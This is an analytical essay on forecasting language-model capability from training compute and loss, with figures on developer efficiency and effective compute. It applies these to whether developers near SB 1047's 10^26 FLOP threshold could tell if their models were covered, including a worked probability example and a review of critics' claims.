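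On that reading, the formulas would be most accurate, because a mistake in E affects both predictions equally and cancels out. But they would add little, since a developer could compare the two amounts of compute directly.

On the other readings, most of the error in the predicted difference between the two scores comes from the less accurate forecast. Suppose a developer can predict its own model's score with a typical error of 2 points, as in Krajewski's experiments, and the reference model's with a typical error of 6 points, as in Owen's. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is √(2² + 6²), or 6.3 points. Even a perfect forecast of the developer's own score would only reduce this to 6 points.

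The two-step method is also hard to use across developers, because losses from different companies aren't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the result depends on the data, the training method and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions, which raises the loss per token even if the model is equally good. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, had the same difficulty comparing training recipes from different years, so they used the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss. A developer forecasting the reference model would also mostly have to predict scores directly from compute, since its rivals' losses are usually secret anyway.

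The distance in compute was not the main obstacle in 2024, because Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was only a factor of 2.6 below the threshold. Under the corrected formula, closing that gap would lower the loss by about 0.012 for models with 20 tokens per parameter. On the invented benchmark above, this would raise a score of 36 percent to 50 percent. If the predicted improvement in loss were wrong by a quarter, the forecast score would be off by only about 4 points. A regulator working from a recent, well-documented model could have made a reasonable estimate, as long as the question was what score Meta would get by scaling up the same recipe.

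The effect of a different recipe is much harder to forecast. Patel and Han trained small models, with up to 10^19 FLOP, on combinations of public data sets and methods from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data over those years had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and improvements in the models had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44. A curve fitted to models trained with the 2019 recipe would therefore badly underestimate the scores of a model trained with the 2025 recipe. The gain may be different at 10^26 FLOP, since some improvements help large models more than small ones.

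Post-training also changes the relation between loss and scores. As Kaplan explains, loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. If these are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as the values suggest, the gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, a second curve fitted to models like GPT-4o would have underestimated o3's score by the full 22 points.

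The relation between loss and benchmark scores has kept changing since reasoning models arrived. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on the index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (52 percent, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other data, but he is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

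A clause that fixes the reference model's methods "in 2024" avoids this drift in principle, because that model never gets the later post-training. But the models with known compute near the threshold are later ones. To use their scores, a forecaster has to subtract the effect of improvements made since 2024, and estimates of that effect are rough.

### The change in OpenAI's loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same private sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses, plotted by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

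In February, a forecaster extending the earlier trend by nine months would have predicted a fall in loss of about 0.017. At the later rate, the fall was about 0.117, which would have taken more than five years on the earlier trend. The forecaster would have had little reason to doubt that trend, because it had lasted for over three years.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. In the corrected formula, raising compute from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.032, and raising it again to 10^27 lowers it by only 0.021. If compute grows at a steady rate, each year's improvement should be smaller than the last. These numbers don't apply to OpenAI's code, which has its own constants, but any formula of this type predicts the same kind of slowdown.

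The break does not refute the formula, because the chart shows release dates, not training compute. Loss can fall faster if a developer suddenly trains much larger models or finds a better recipe. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI did both. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of unused computing capacity for larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. The published losses fit this account. Mowshowitz notes that they barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply by GPT-6.2.

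Part of the break could also come from a flaw in the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts. It is also unclear whether the published figures correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but that change came too early to explain a break in February 2026.

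Two capability indices, including Epoch AI's, show no break matching the one in the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a later METR note that tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. By contrast, Epoch AI found that progress on most of its capability measures sped up around late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed almost level. A forecaster using the two-step method would have gone wrong only at the second step in late 2024, but at both steps in 2026.

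Neither break changes the standard in a clause with a fixed 2024 reference model. Both change what a developer can expect of its own next model, which is the forecast with the better record. In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers could presumably foresee the improvement from their own experiments, but an outside regulator with only the published history could not, and would have had good reason to accept a forecast that turned out to be far too low.

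## How much do models trained with the same compute differ?

A scaling fit gives one score for each amount of compute, but the models used to fit it scatter around the curve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU than GPT-3, though OpenAI trained both with about the same amount of compute. The newer model benefited from five years of better methods. Models of the same age can also perform very differently, so specifying the year and the amount of compute does not determine how good the reference model is.

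### What a count of training operations leaves out

Researchers often compare two training methods by how many times more compute the worse one needs to reach the same result. They call this factor the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a score that a new one reaches with 10^25, the gain is threefold.

Data quality is probably the biggest source of such gains. A compute threshold counts an operation the same whether the model is training on spam or a good textbook. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a large comparison of web data sets in which most of the older ones were within a factor of three of each other, while the creators of a newer set reported a tenfold gain. The advantage may depend on the size of the run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a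 paper claiming that filtering out poor text helps small runs but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

Architecture, the design of the network, also matters. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so two models with the same FLOP count can have very different total sizes. Estimates of the gain over an ordinary design vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues use a twofold gain, while Forethought cites one estimate of sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and another of twentyfold at 10^20 FLOP.

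Developers also choose how to divide their compute between a larger model and more data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that correcting the division common around 2020, which gave models too little data, was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.75 for small models and by 4 for the largest models of the time. Many developers now deliberately train smaller models on more data than would minimize loss, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model with 913 billion parameters, and the corrected Hoffmann formula in the previous section predicts a loss of 1.880. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same compute trains a model with 289 billion parameters and a predicted loss of 1.886. The second model is less than a third of the size of the first, but it takes about 1.7 times as much compute as an efficiently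 divided run, which would reach the same loss with about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Distillation shifts part of the compute to the teacher model, and synthetic data shifts it to the model that generates the text. The usual formula for training compute leaves this out, though some rules count part of it.

Rules also differ on whether to count post-training. Even a rule that counts every training operation does not measure how much each operation achieves, and the reasoning techniques of late 2024 had an effect far out of proportion to their compute. Counts of training operations also exclude the computing time a model uses to answer questions, and that time can double its score on a mathematics test.

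### Kaplan's comparison of loss and capability

Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure makes it possible to separate some of these causes. Kaplan compared models' pretraining losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The table gives his figures as 机器之心 reported them. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same scores for the first seven models, with some rounding.

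| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |

The losses are again comparable only within a company. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public index, because Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and applied it to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. (The scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 in the previous section are on Anthropic's scale.) Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, which could inflate Claude's scores relative to OpenAI's but should not affect comparisons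 within either company.

The three Sonnet models came out over eight months and gained 10.5 points with no visible change in loss. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic's index rose by about 15.5 points a year, or 10.3 points every eight months, before its models began improving faster in 2026. The Sonnet models therefore improved at about Anthropic's usual pace for that earlier period.

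OpenAI's models differ even more, with o3 scoring 22 points above GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, and it scores 10 points above GPT-4o but 12 below o3. So a better pretrained model helps, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can help more. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that loss tends to determine a model's minimum capability but not its maximum.

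Models with the same pretraining loss can differ in training compute. A developer with better data reaches a given loss with fewer operations, and reinforcement learning adds operations without changing the pretraining loss. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used for reinforcement learning on o1 and o3, so some of their lead may come from extra training compute. They also reason at length before answering, which GPT-4o does not. The table therefore shows how much capability can vary among models with the same pretraining loss, but not how much it varies among models trained with 10^26 FLOP. To measure that, researchers need models whose training compute they know or can estimate.

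### How much depends on the developer

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each, they had an amount of training compute and a score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

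The log-odds of a score y are ln(y / (1 − y)), which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The period term is the same for every model released in the same period of the sample, so it captures methods that spread across the industry. The developer term captures how much better a company's models do than expected from their compute and release date. The remainder is specific to each model.

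Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores, and the developer explained 14 to 18 percent. The remainder was 47 percent. Among ten major developers, compute's share rose to 45 percent and the remainder fell to 36 percent.

Models from Microsoft and Nvidia performed about as well as small developers' models trained with about 60 times as much compute, and DeepSeek's performed as well as those trained with 2.3 times as much. Models from the same company also differed, and after adjusting for compute, developer and period, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the factor was 186, possibly because some developers had trained their models specifically for mathematics.

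These factors overstate differences in skill, partly because Mertens and colleagues usually calculated compute from only the new model's own parameters and tokens. They therefore credited a distilled model with efficiency that partly came from its teacher. For example, Nvidia's Minitron 4B was the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15 percent on the test, and it used a fiftieth of the compute of the first one to do so, but Nvidia had made it by pruning and distilling a larger model. Microsoft's Phi models, which relied on synthetic data, are a similar case.

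The estimates for the companies most likely to train at 10^26 FLOP are also very imprecise. OpenAI's developer term corresponds to a factor of about 10, but the range within one standard error is 1.4 to 79, so the data are only weak evidence that OpenAI was more efficient than a small developer.

Mertens and colleagues refitted the equation to the larger half of the major developers' models, 61 in all. In that fit, xAI was the most efficient of the four leading American companies and Google the least, with a 6.6-fold difference between them. That figure is probably a better guide than the factor of 60 to the spread between large runs, though it rests on few models and on outsiders' guesses at their compute.

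### Turning a gap in scores into a gap in compute

Effective compute expresses a model's performance as an amount of compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency relative to a baseline method

In backslashN's LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that methods which became available in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP without them, a model of the same quality would take 10^26 FLOP with them. Measured against the older methods, the new model would have an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

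The efficiency factor can be worked out from scores. One divides the difference in log-odds by the slope, the amount by which ten times the compute raises the log-odds, and takes ten to that power:

factor = 10^(difference in log-odds / slope)

Suppose two models trained with the same compute score 50 and 60 percent on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing. Their log-odds are 0 and 0.405. Dividing the difference by Mertens's slope of 0.789 gives 0.514, so the better model performs as if it had 10^0.514, or 3.3, times the compute.

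The equivalent difference in compute depends heavily on the slope, because it takes more compute to make up a given difference in scores when the curve is flatter. Changing the slope by one standard error in either direction gives a factor between 2.6 and 4.8. For the larger models from major developers, the slope was only 0.467, and the same ten-point gap corresponds to a factor of 7.4. Near the top of the scale, even with the steeper slope, the gap between 85 and 95 percent corresponds to a factor of 34.

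Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because their data did not include the compute those models use when answering. Kaplan's figures still allow a rough conversion of o1's lead over GPT-4o into training compute. That lead is 15.5 points, which is how much Anthropic's index rose in a year at the old pace. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the compute used to train notable models, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of efficiency gains, all around three- to fourfold a year. Together these multiply effective compute by 12 to 16 each year, so o1 performed as if OpenAI had trained GPT-4o with 12 to 16 times the compute. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that the reasoning techniques are equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in compute.

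The agreement is partly luck. Epoch AI's article estimates that efficiency improves about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. With those numbers, o1's lead becomes a factor of 41, with a range of 8 to 205. The conversion also assumes that a point on the index always represents the same amount of improvement, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property.

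### Compute matters more as the gap widens

Compute is still a useful predictor in general. Training compute differs by a factor of 1,321 between the 5th and 95th percentiles of Mertens's sample, which is much larger than most of the differences in efficiency.

If the logarithms of the model-specific efficiency factors follow a bell curve, a 41-fold range between the 10th and 90th percentiles implies a standard deviation of 0.63 powers of ten. For two models from the same developer and period, the one with twice the compute then scores higher about 63 percent of the time, rising to 87 percent with ten times the compute and 99 percent with a hundred times. A law that distinguishes models at 10^26 FLOP from those at 10^24 will therefore nearly always place the better model above the threshold, but one that has to distinguish 10^26 from 5 × 10^25 will do only slightly better than chance.

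Mertens and colleagues go further and attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. They mainly compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their sample, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two, while the growth in compute alone predicted a rise of 2.9. By this estimate, compute explains the entire improvement, and GPT-4.5 was rather inefficient for the compute used to train it.

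But the result relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is seven times the highest estimate from hardware evidence and over 60 times Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores. With the slope unchanged, compute explains about 90 percent of the improvement under the hardware estimate and about 60 percent under Epoch AI's, rather than all of it. Scale was still the main driver when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose compute figures came from the same outside source. That finding is therefore fairly safe, but the
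share of the improvement that compute explains remains uncertain.

Kaplan holds nearly the opposite view, that progress in algorithms has dominated the recent growth in capability. Both can be right, because they cover different years and models. The sample ended in March 2025, after developers had spent two years making models larger. Progress at the frontier depended less on scale when the sample included the ten reasoning models that the researchers had set aside. By 2026, Anthropic was advancing the frontier with models below 10^26 FLOP, some of which must have outperformed older models trained with more compute. Compute explains a lot of the improvement in models from 2022 to 2025, but much less of the difference between two large models from 2026.

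### Do efficient methods work equally well at every scale?

Effective compute is easiest to use if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Researchers could then measure the saving in small runs and apply it at 10^26 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important methods save different proportions at different scales.

One group of researchers started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, with up to 29 million parameters, and removed one improvement at a time to measure its contribution. Most increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, such as better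 data, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

They then compared two types of network across a range of sizes. The older type, called an LSTM, processes text one token at a time. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the basis of nearly all current language models. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a fairly high loss, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one, which takes more compute. Extending the two curves to the compute typical of 2023 gave a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between parameters and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements brought the total to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that total came from the switch to Transformers and the better division of compute, the two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

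The exact numbers are not very reliable. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic, because the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend about five orders of magnitude beyond that. The threshold is a thousand times higher still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the gains have been greater for large runs but suggests another cause, which is that developers were planning ever larger runs and so looked for methods that would work well at that scale.

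In an extreme version of that paper's model, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. If T is smaller than A, improving A does nothing. A company training at 10^24 FLOP could then copy the best laboratory's methods and still benefit less from them than the laboratory does at 10^26 FLOP. Applying the laboratory's efficiency factor to the company's model would therefore overestimate that model's effective compute.

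The estimated difference also depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models whose efficiency seems to grow by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers, if the gain over Transformers is assumed to be a constant factor of two. A statement that a model has "an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP" therefore means little without the name of the baseline method. For SB 1047's clause, the baseline would have to be some method from 2024.

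The Transformer's advantage doesn't help distinguish 2024's large models, because nearly all were Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the small changes made to the Transformer after 2017 had almost the same effect at every size they tested. Large differences between contemporary models more likely come from data, distillation and post-training, but there is little evidence on how their effects vary with scale. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably benefits from scale, partly because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but knows of no experiment that measures the effect cleanly.

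### The range of models that 10^26 FLOP can produce

These spreads can replace the invented factors of two and ten in the earlier comparison of possible reference models. In the table below, a typical model trained with 10^26 FLOP in late 2024 is the middle of the range, with half of each spread on either side on a logarithmic scale. The last column again assumes that methods became 6.3 times as efficient over the following two years.

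| Spread in efficiency | Effective compute of a 10^26 model | MMLU-Pro score if the middle model gets 70% | Compute a typical developer needs to match it at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-fold, between models from one developer | 1.6 × 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26 | 55–82% | 2.5 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 6.6-fold, between four leading companies | 3.9 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^26 | 66–74% | 6.2 × 10^24 to 4.1 × 10^25 |

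In the first row, two years of progress only just offset the high standard set by a good reference model. A typical developer would still need the full 10^26 FLOP to match it, so the equivalence clause would add almost nothing to the plain compute test. With a poor reference model, the clause would cover runs a fortieth of that size.

The second row is narrower partly because it compares company averages, which leave out the differences between each company's own models. The first row probably overstates the spread at the threshold, since most of its models were far smaller than a model at the threshold would be. A company will also take more care over a model that costs $70 million to train than over one of a dozen small experiments. Still, a leading laboratory spent heavily on GPT-4.5, and o3 outscored it by 12 points within months.

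## Could a developer work out whether its model is covered?

Models trained with the same compute differ so much that a developer just below the threshold could only have estimated how its model would compare with the reference model. Under SB 1047's equivalence clause, the developer would have had to make that estimate before training and could have been penalized if it was wrong. The wording discussed here is from April 2024 unless otherwise noted.

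### What the developer had to decide, and when

A developer planning a new model first had to work out whether the bill applied to that model. The bill did not require the developer to file its answer and gave it no way to get an official ruling. A developer that decided its model was not covered could go ahead.

The California Legislature gave developers of covered models two options before training. One was to claim a "limited duty exemption", which required them to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, such as making it significantly easier to build a weapon capable of mass casualties or to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also had to rule out the possibility that the model came close to such a capability, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications.

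The other option was to train under safeguards. The developer had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that specified which tests it would run after training. It also had to give a copy of the protocol to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office.

| Stage | Decision | Certified under penalty of perjury? | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Is the model covered? | No | Compute budget, smaller runs, forecasts |
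| Before training | Does it qualify for the exemption? | Yes, if the developer claims it | The same |
| After training | Do tests rule out a hazardous capability? | Yes, if the developer claims the exemption | Tests of the finished model |
| Every year | Has the developer met its duties? | Yes, unless the model is exempt | Test results and records |

The tests after training were for hazardous capabilities, not for whether the model was covered. The bill did not require a developer to compare its finished model with the reference model, even though the developer could not have measured its own model any earlier.

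Opponents objected to the order of these steps. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, says developers had to certify safety "before they have even begun testing the model". That was true only of developers who claimed the exemption early. The April amendments changed "shall" to "may", so an unsure developer could train the model under safeguards, test it and then claim the exemption.

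Cloud companies also faced the coverage question, with less information than developers. The operator of a large computing cluster had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and keep the records for seven years. Under the plain compute test, the operator could compare a customer's usage with a stated figure. The equivalence clause had no such figure, and the operator would not normally know how efficient the customer's methods were.

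### Good-faith mistakes

Under the bill, a developer that made a "good faith error regarding a limited duty exemption" still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties.

This protection did not extend to mistakes about coverage. A developer that honestly but wrongly concluded that its model was not covered had not claimed an exemption, so its mistake was not an error "regarding" an exemption. It also could not correct the mistake once training had begun, because the safeguards had to be in place beforehand.

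The clause's wording gave some protection to a developer that underestimated its model. If coverage depended on what one could reasonably expect at the planning stage, a careful forecast that turned out too low was not a mistake, and the model was never covered. The underestimate mattered if the forecast was careless, or if a court read the clause as taking later results into account.

A developer in doubt could also have claimed the exemption as a precaution, on the basis that its model qualified even if it was covered, because the bill did protect good-faith errors about exemptions. But qualifying was difficult. The simplest way was for the new model to be weaker than an exempt model, or than an uncovered one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", and a company trying to build the best model of its size could seldom have promised that. Otherwise, the company had to rule out hazardous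 capabilities in a model it had not yet trained.

Perjury was a smaller risk than critics suggested. Chamber of Progress points out that it carries up to four years in prison in California. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a conviction requires wilfully stating that information is true while knowing it is false, and quotes Senator Wiener: "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." A developer that thought its model was not covered would not have certified anything, so its risk was a civil lawsuit.

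### What a mistake could cost

Only the state's Attorney General could sue for a violation. The court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. The penalty provisions left it unclear whether skipping several safeguards counted as one violation or several. If it counted as several, the maximum penalty for each one after the first could be three times as high.

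A court could order a developer to stop an activity or delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the March version applied the same limit to damages and shutdown orders, but in the April text the limit covered only injunctions and deletion. The civil penalty had no such condition, so a developer could have owed it for a harmless mistake about coverage that had gone undetected until the Attorney General found it.

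The Attorney General might have learned of the mistake from published benchmark scores or from an employee. The bill protected employees who disclosed information they had reasonable cause to believe showed a violation. If an employee had disclosed an internal forecast that the model had a substantial chance of matching the reference model, the forecast could have become evidence.

The bill already provided for official guidance on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" for deciding coverage before the California Legislature amended it in June. The June text replaced this phrase with "information" and set a deadline of 1 July 2026 for the guidance. It also barred civil penalties for violations before 1 January 2026. If the equivalence clause had survived on that timetable, developers could have been penalised for violations in the six months before the guidance was due.

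### A worked example

This case is invented. In late 2025, a company plans to train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It thinks its methods are twice as efficient as the 2024 baseline, which is what about nine months of ordinary progress would bring. The planned model's effective compute is therefore:

4 × 10^25 × 2 = 8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 80 percent of the threshold, but the company is unsure about its own efficiency and the quality of the reference model. Suppose the logarithm of the true figure follows a bell curve centred on this estimate, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 2. Then the true figure has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26.

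To equal the reference model, the true figure has to be at least 1.25 times the estimate. In standard deviations, that is:

ln(1.25) / ln(2) = 0.223 / 0.693 = 0.32

About 37 percent of the area under a bell curve lies more than 0.32 standard deviations above the centre, so the model has about a 37 percent chance of matching or exceeding the reference model.

The clause also covered "similar" performance. If a model is similar when its effective compute is within a factor of 1.5 of the threshold, the bar drops to 10^26 / 1.5, or 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is now 1.2 times the bar instead of below it:

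ln(1.2) / ln(2) = 0.182 / 0.693 = 0.26

The chance of coverage is about 60 percent, which is the area under the curve above a point 0.26 standard deviations below the centre. The table gives the chance for other amounts of uncertainty.

| One standard deviation | Chance of equalling or exceeding 10^26 | Chance of coming within a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.2 | 11% | 84% |
| Factor of 2 | 37% | 60% |
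| Factor of 3 | 42% | 57% |
| Factor of 4.3 | 44% | 55% |

The last row uses the spread that Mertens and colleagues found between models from the same developer. As the uncertainty grows, both chances approach 50 percent. Better forecasting alone would not settle whether the model is covered, because the answer also depends on how "similar" is defined. With the small uncertainty in the first row, the model is probably covered if "similar" includes a factor of 1.5 and probably not covered if the model has to equal the reference. That factor corresponds to only about three percentage points on the MMLU-Pro benchmark for a model scoring around 70 percent.

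Testing the finished model would remove only some of the uncertainty. Suppose the company's own efficiency and the quality of the reference model contribute equally and independently to the uncertainty. Testing removes the first and leaves a standard deviation of about a factor of 1.6. If the results match the company's forecast exactly, the chances change from 37 and 60 percent to 32 and 65 percent.

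### What the calculation leaves out

The example uses a typical 2024 developer as the baseline. If the reference model is instead the best that a leading laboratory could have built, and that laboratory was twice as efficient as a typical developer, the company's effective compute relative to that laboratory is only 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The chance of equalling the reference model falls to 9 percent, and the chance of coming within a factor of 1.5 falls to 23 percent. The choice of reference model therefore affects the result more than raising the uncertainty from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4.3 does.

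The reason the company is twice as efficient also matters. An improvement that every developer shares counts under any reading of the clause, but a secret method may not count if the clause refers to amounts of compute rather than scores.

The company supplies the efficiency estimate and has a reason to keep it low. If it puts its efficiency advantage at 1.5 instead of 2, the chance of coming within a factor of 1.5 of the threshold drops from 60 to 44 percent, which means the model is probably not covered. An outsider would struggle to show that 1.5 was wrong.

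This calculation also uses effective compute as a proxy for benchmark scores, although the model might match the reference model on some benchmarks and not on others. Whether a 37 percent chance of a match is enough to say that one "could reasonably be expected" is a legal question.

The financial risk is easier to estimate. At Jack Clark's 2024 estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, this training run costs $28 million. If compute were the only development cost apart from labour, the maximum penalty would be $2.8 million for a first violation and $8.4 million for each later one. Data, experiments and failed runs would raise these figures. Even with a 60 percent chance of coverage, the expected penalty for a first violation is at most about $1.7 million, and less if the Attorney General might not sue or the court might not impose the maximum. A company that considered only the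 penalty might have taken the risk. A company about to build a business on the model would have worried more about damages and a shutdown order, which the penalty cap did not limit.

### Three developers

At first, a developer far below the threshold could easily have worked out whether its model was covered. Suppose it trains with 10^24 FLOP, at a cost of about $700,000 in 2024 prices, using methods twice as efficient as the baseline. Its effective compute is a fiftieth of the threshold. Even with an uncertainty of a factor of 4.3, and with "similar" taken to mean within a factor of 1.5, the chance that the model is covered is under 1 percent.

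This would not have lasted, because the standard stayed at the 2024 level. If efficiency doubles every nine months, it increases a hundredfold in about five years, so by the end of 2029 an ordinary run of 10^24 FLOP would match the reference model.

The developer in the worked example is just below the threshold, where coverage is most uncertain. The plain compute test settles the question for runs above 10^26 FLOP. With a standard deviation of a factor of 2, the developer's model has more than a 10 percent chance of equalling the reference model if its training run exceeds about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. To lower that chance from 37 to 10 percent, the developer would have had to cut its training run roughly in half, and it still would not have been certain.

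The rules differed for fine-tuning another company's model, because the main duties did not apply to "derivative" models. The April text counted any "modified or unmodified copy" as derivative, however much further training it received. A company that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 therefore did not have to forecast anything before it started, whatever the result might score. Brookings lists this among the bill's real problems, since the May version let a developer alter someone else's model indefinitely without taking over the liability.

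The bill was less clear about a few lesser duties. In April, its duties to report safety incidents and publish prices applied to developers of covered models, with no exception for derivative models. So a fine-tuner whose model matched the reference model might have had to work out whether its own model was covered, unless the fine-tuner counted as an "application developer using sourced models", which the bill did not treat as a developer.

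The June amendments limited incident reporting to developers of original models. They also provided that a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original's training compute no longer counted as a derivative. For Llama 3.1, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, that boundary would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A fine-tuner that knows the original figure can check this by dividing its own compute by it, and the amendments required developers of covered models to give fine-tuners the information needed.

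### Who would have faced real doubt?

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. The committee partly agreed, finding that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity". It asked who would decide which benchmarks counted and recorded Wiener's promise to make coverage easier to determine. It also noted that a training run of 10^26 operations was out of reach for "all but a handful of entities".

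The coalition's complaint fits a developer just below the threshold very well, but not one training with 10^24 FLOP in 2025. That developer could have ignored every disputed phrase and still been nearly certain whether its model was covered.

Other critics thought the bill would affect many more developers. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), a post from the research company Answer.AI, warned that the definition "could encompass a wide range of open-source models". This was wrong for 2024, at least under the example's assumptions. Llama 3.1 405B was among the largest open-weight models of that year. If Meta's methods were typical and one standard deviation is a factor of 2, it had about an 8 percent chance of equalling the reference model and a 21 percent chance of coming within a factor of 1.5. Most other open models used far less compute.

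An essay in the newsletter From the New World objected more narrowly that startups would face the same rules even if they stayed under the compute limit by building more efficient models. This is largely right, since the clause was meant to cover such models, although a startup with an unusually good method might have fallen outside it on the stricter reading of "sufficiently large". But the essay overstated the test by saying the clause covered models that matched on "any" of several unspecified benchmarks, when the bill referred to general performance.

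Wiener replied to such criticism in an open letter, writing that he had always intended startups to "continue innovating unimpeded" while the requirements applied to large, well-resourced developers. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* described the number of affected developers as "extremely small", and Brookings wrote that it was a misrepresentation to say the bill applied directly to small businesses and startups. The page and Brookings were both describing the later text, which included a $100 million cost condition. Brookings also wrote that the bill had originally defined covered models only by the computing power used to train them, but this omits the equivalence clause. Brookings's defence is sound for the bill the governor vetoed, but it does not answer critics of the spring version.

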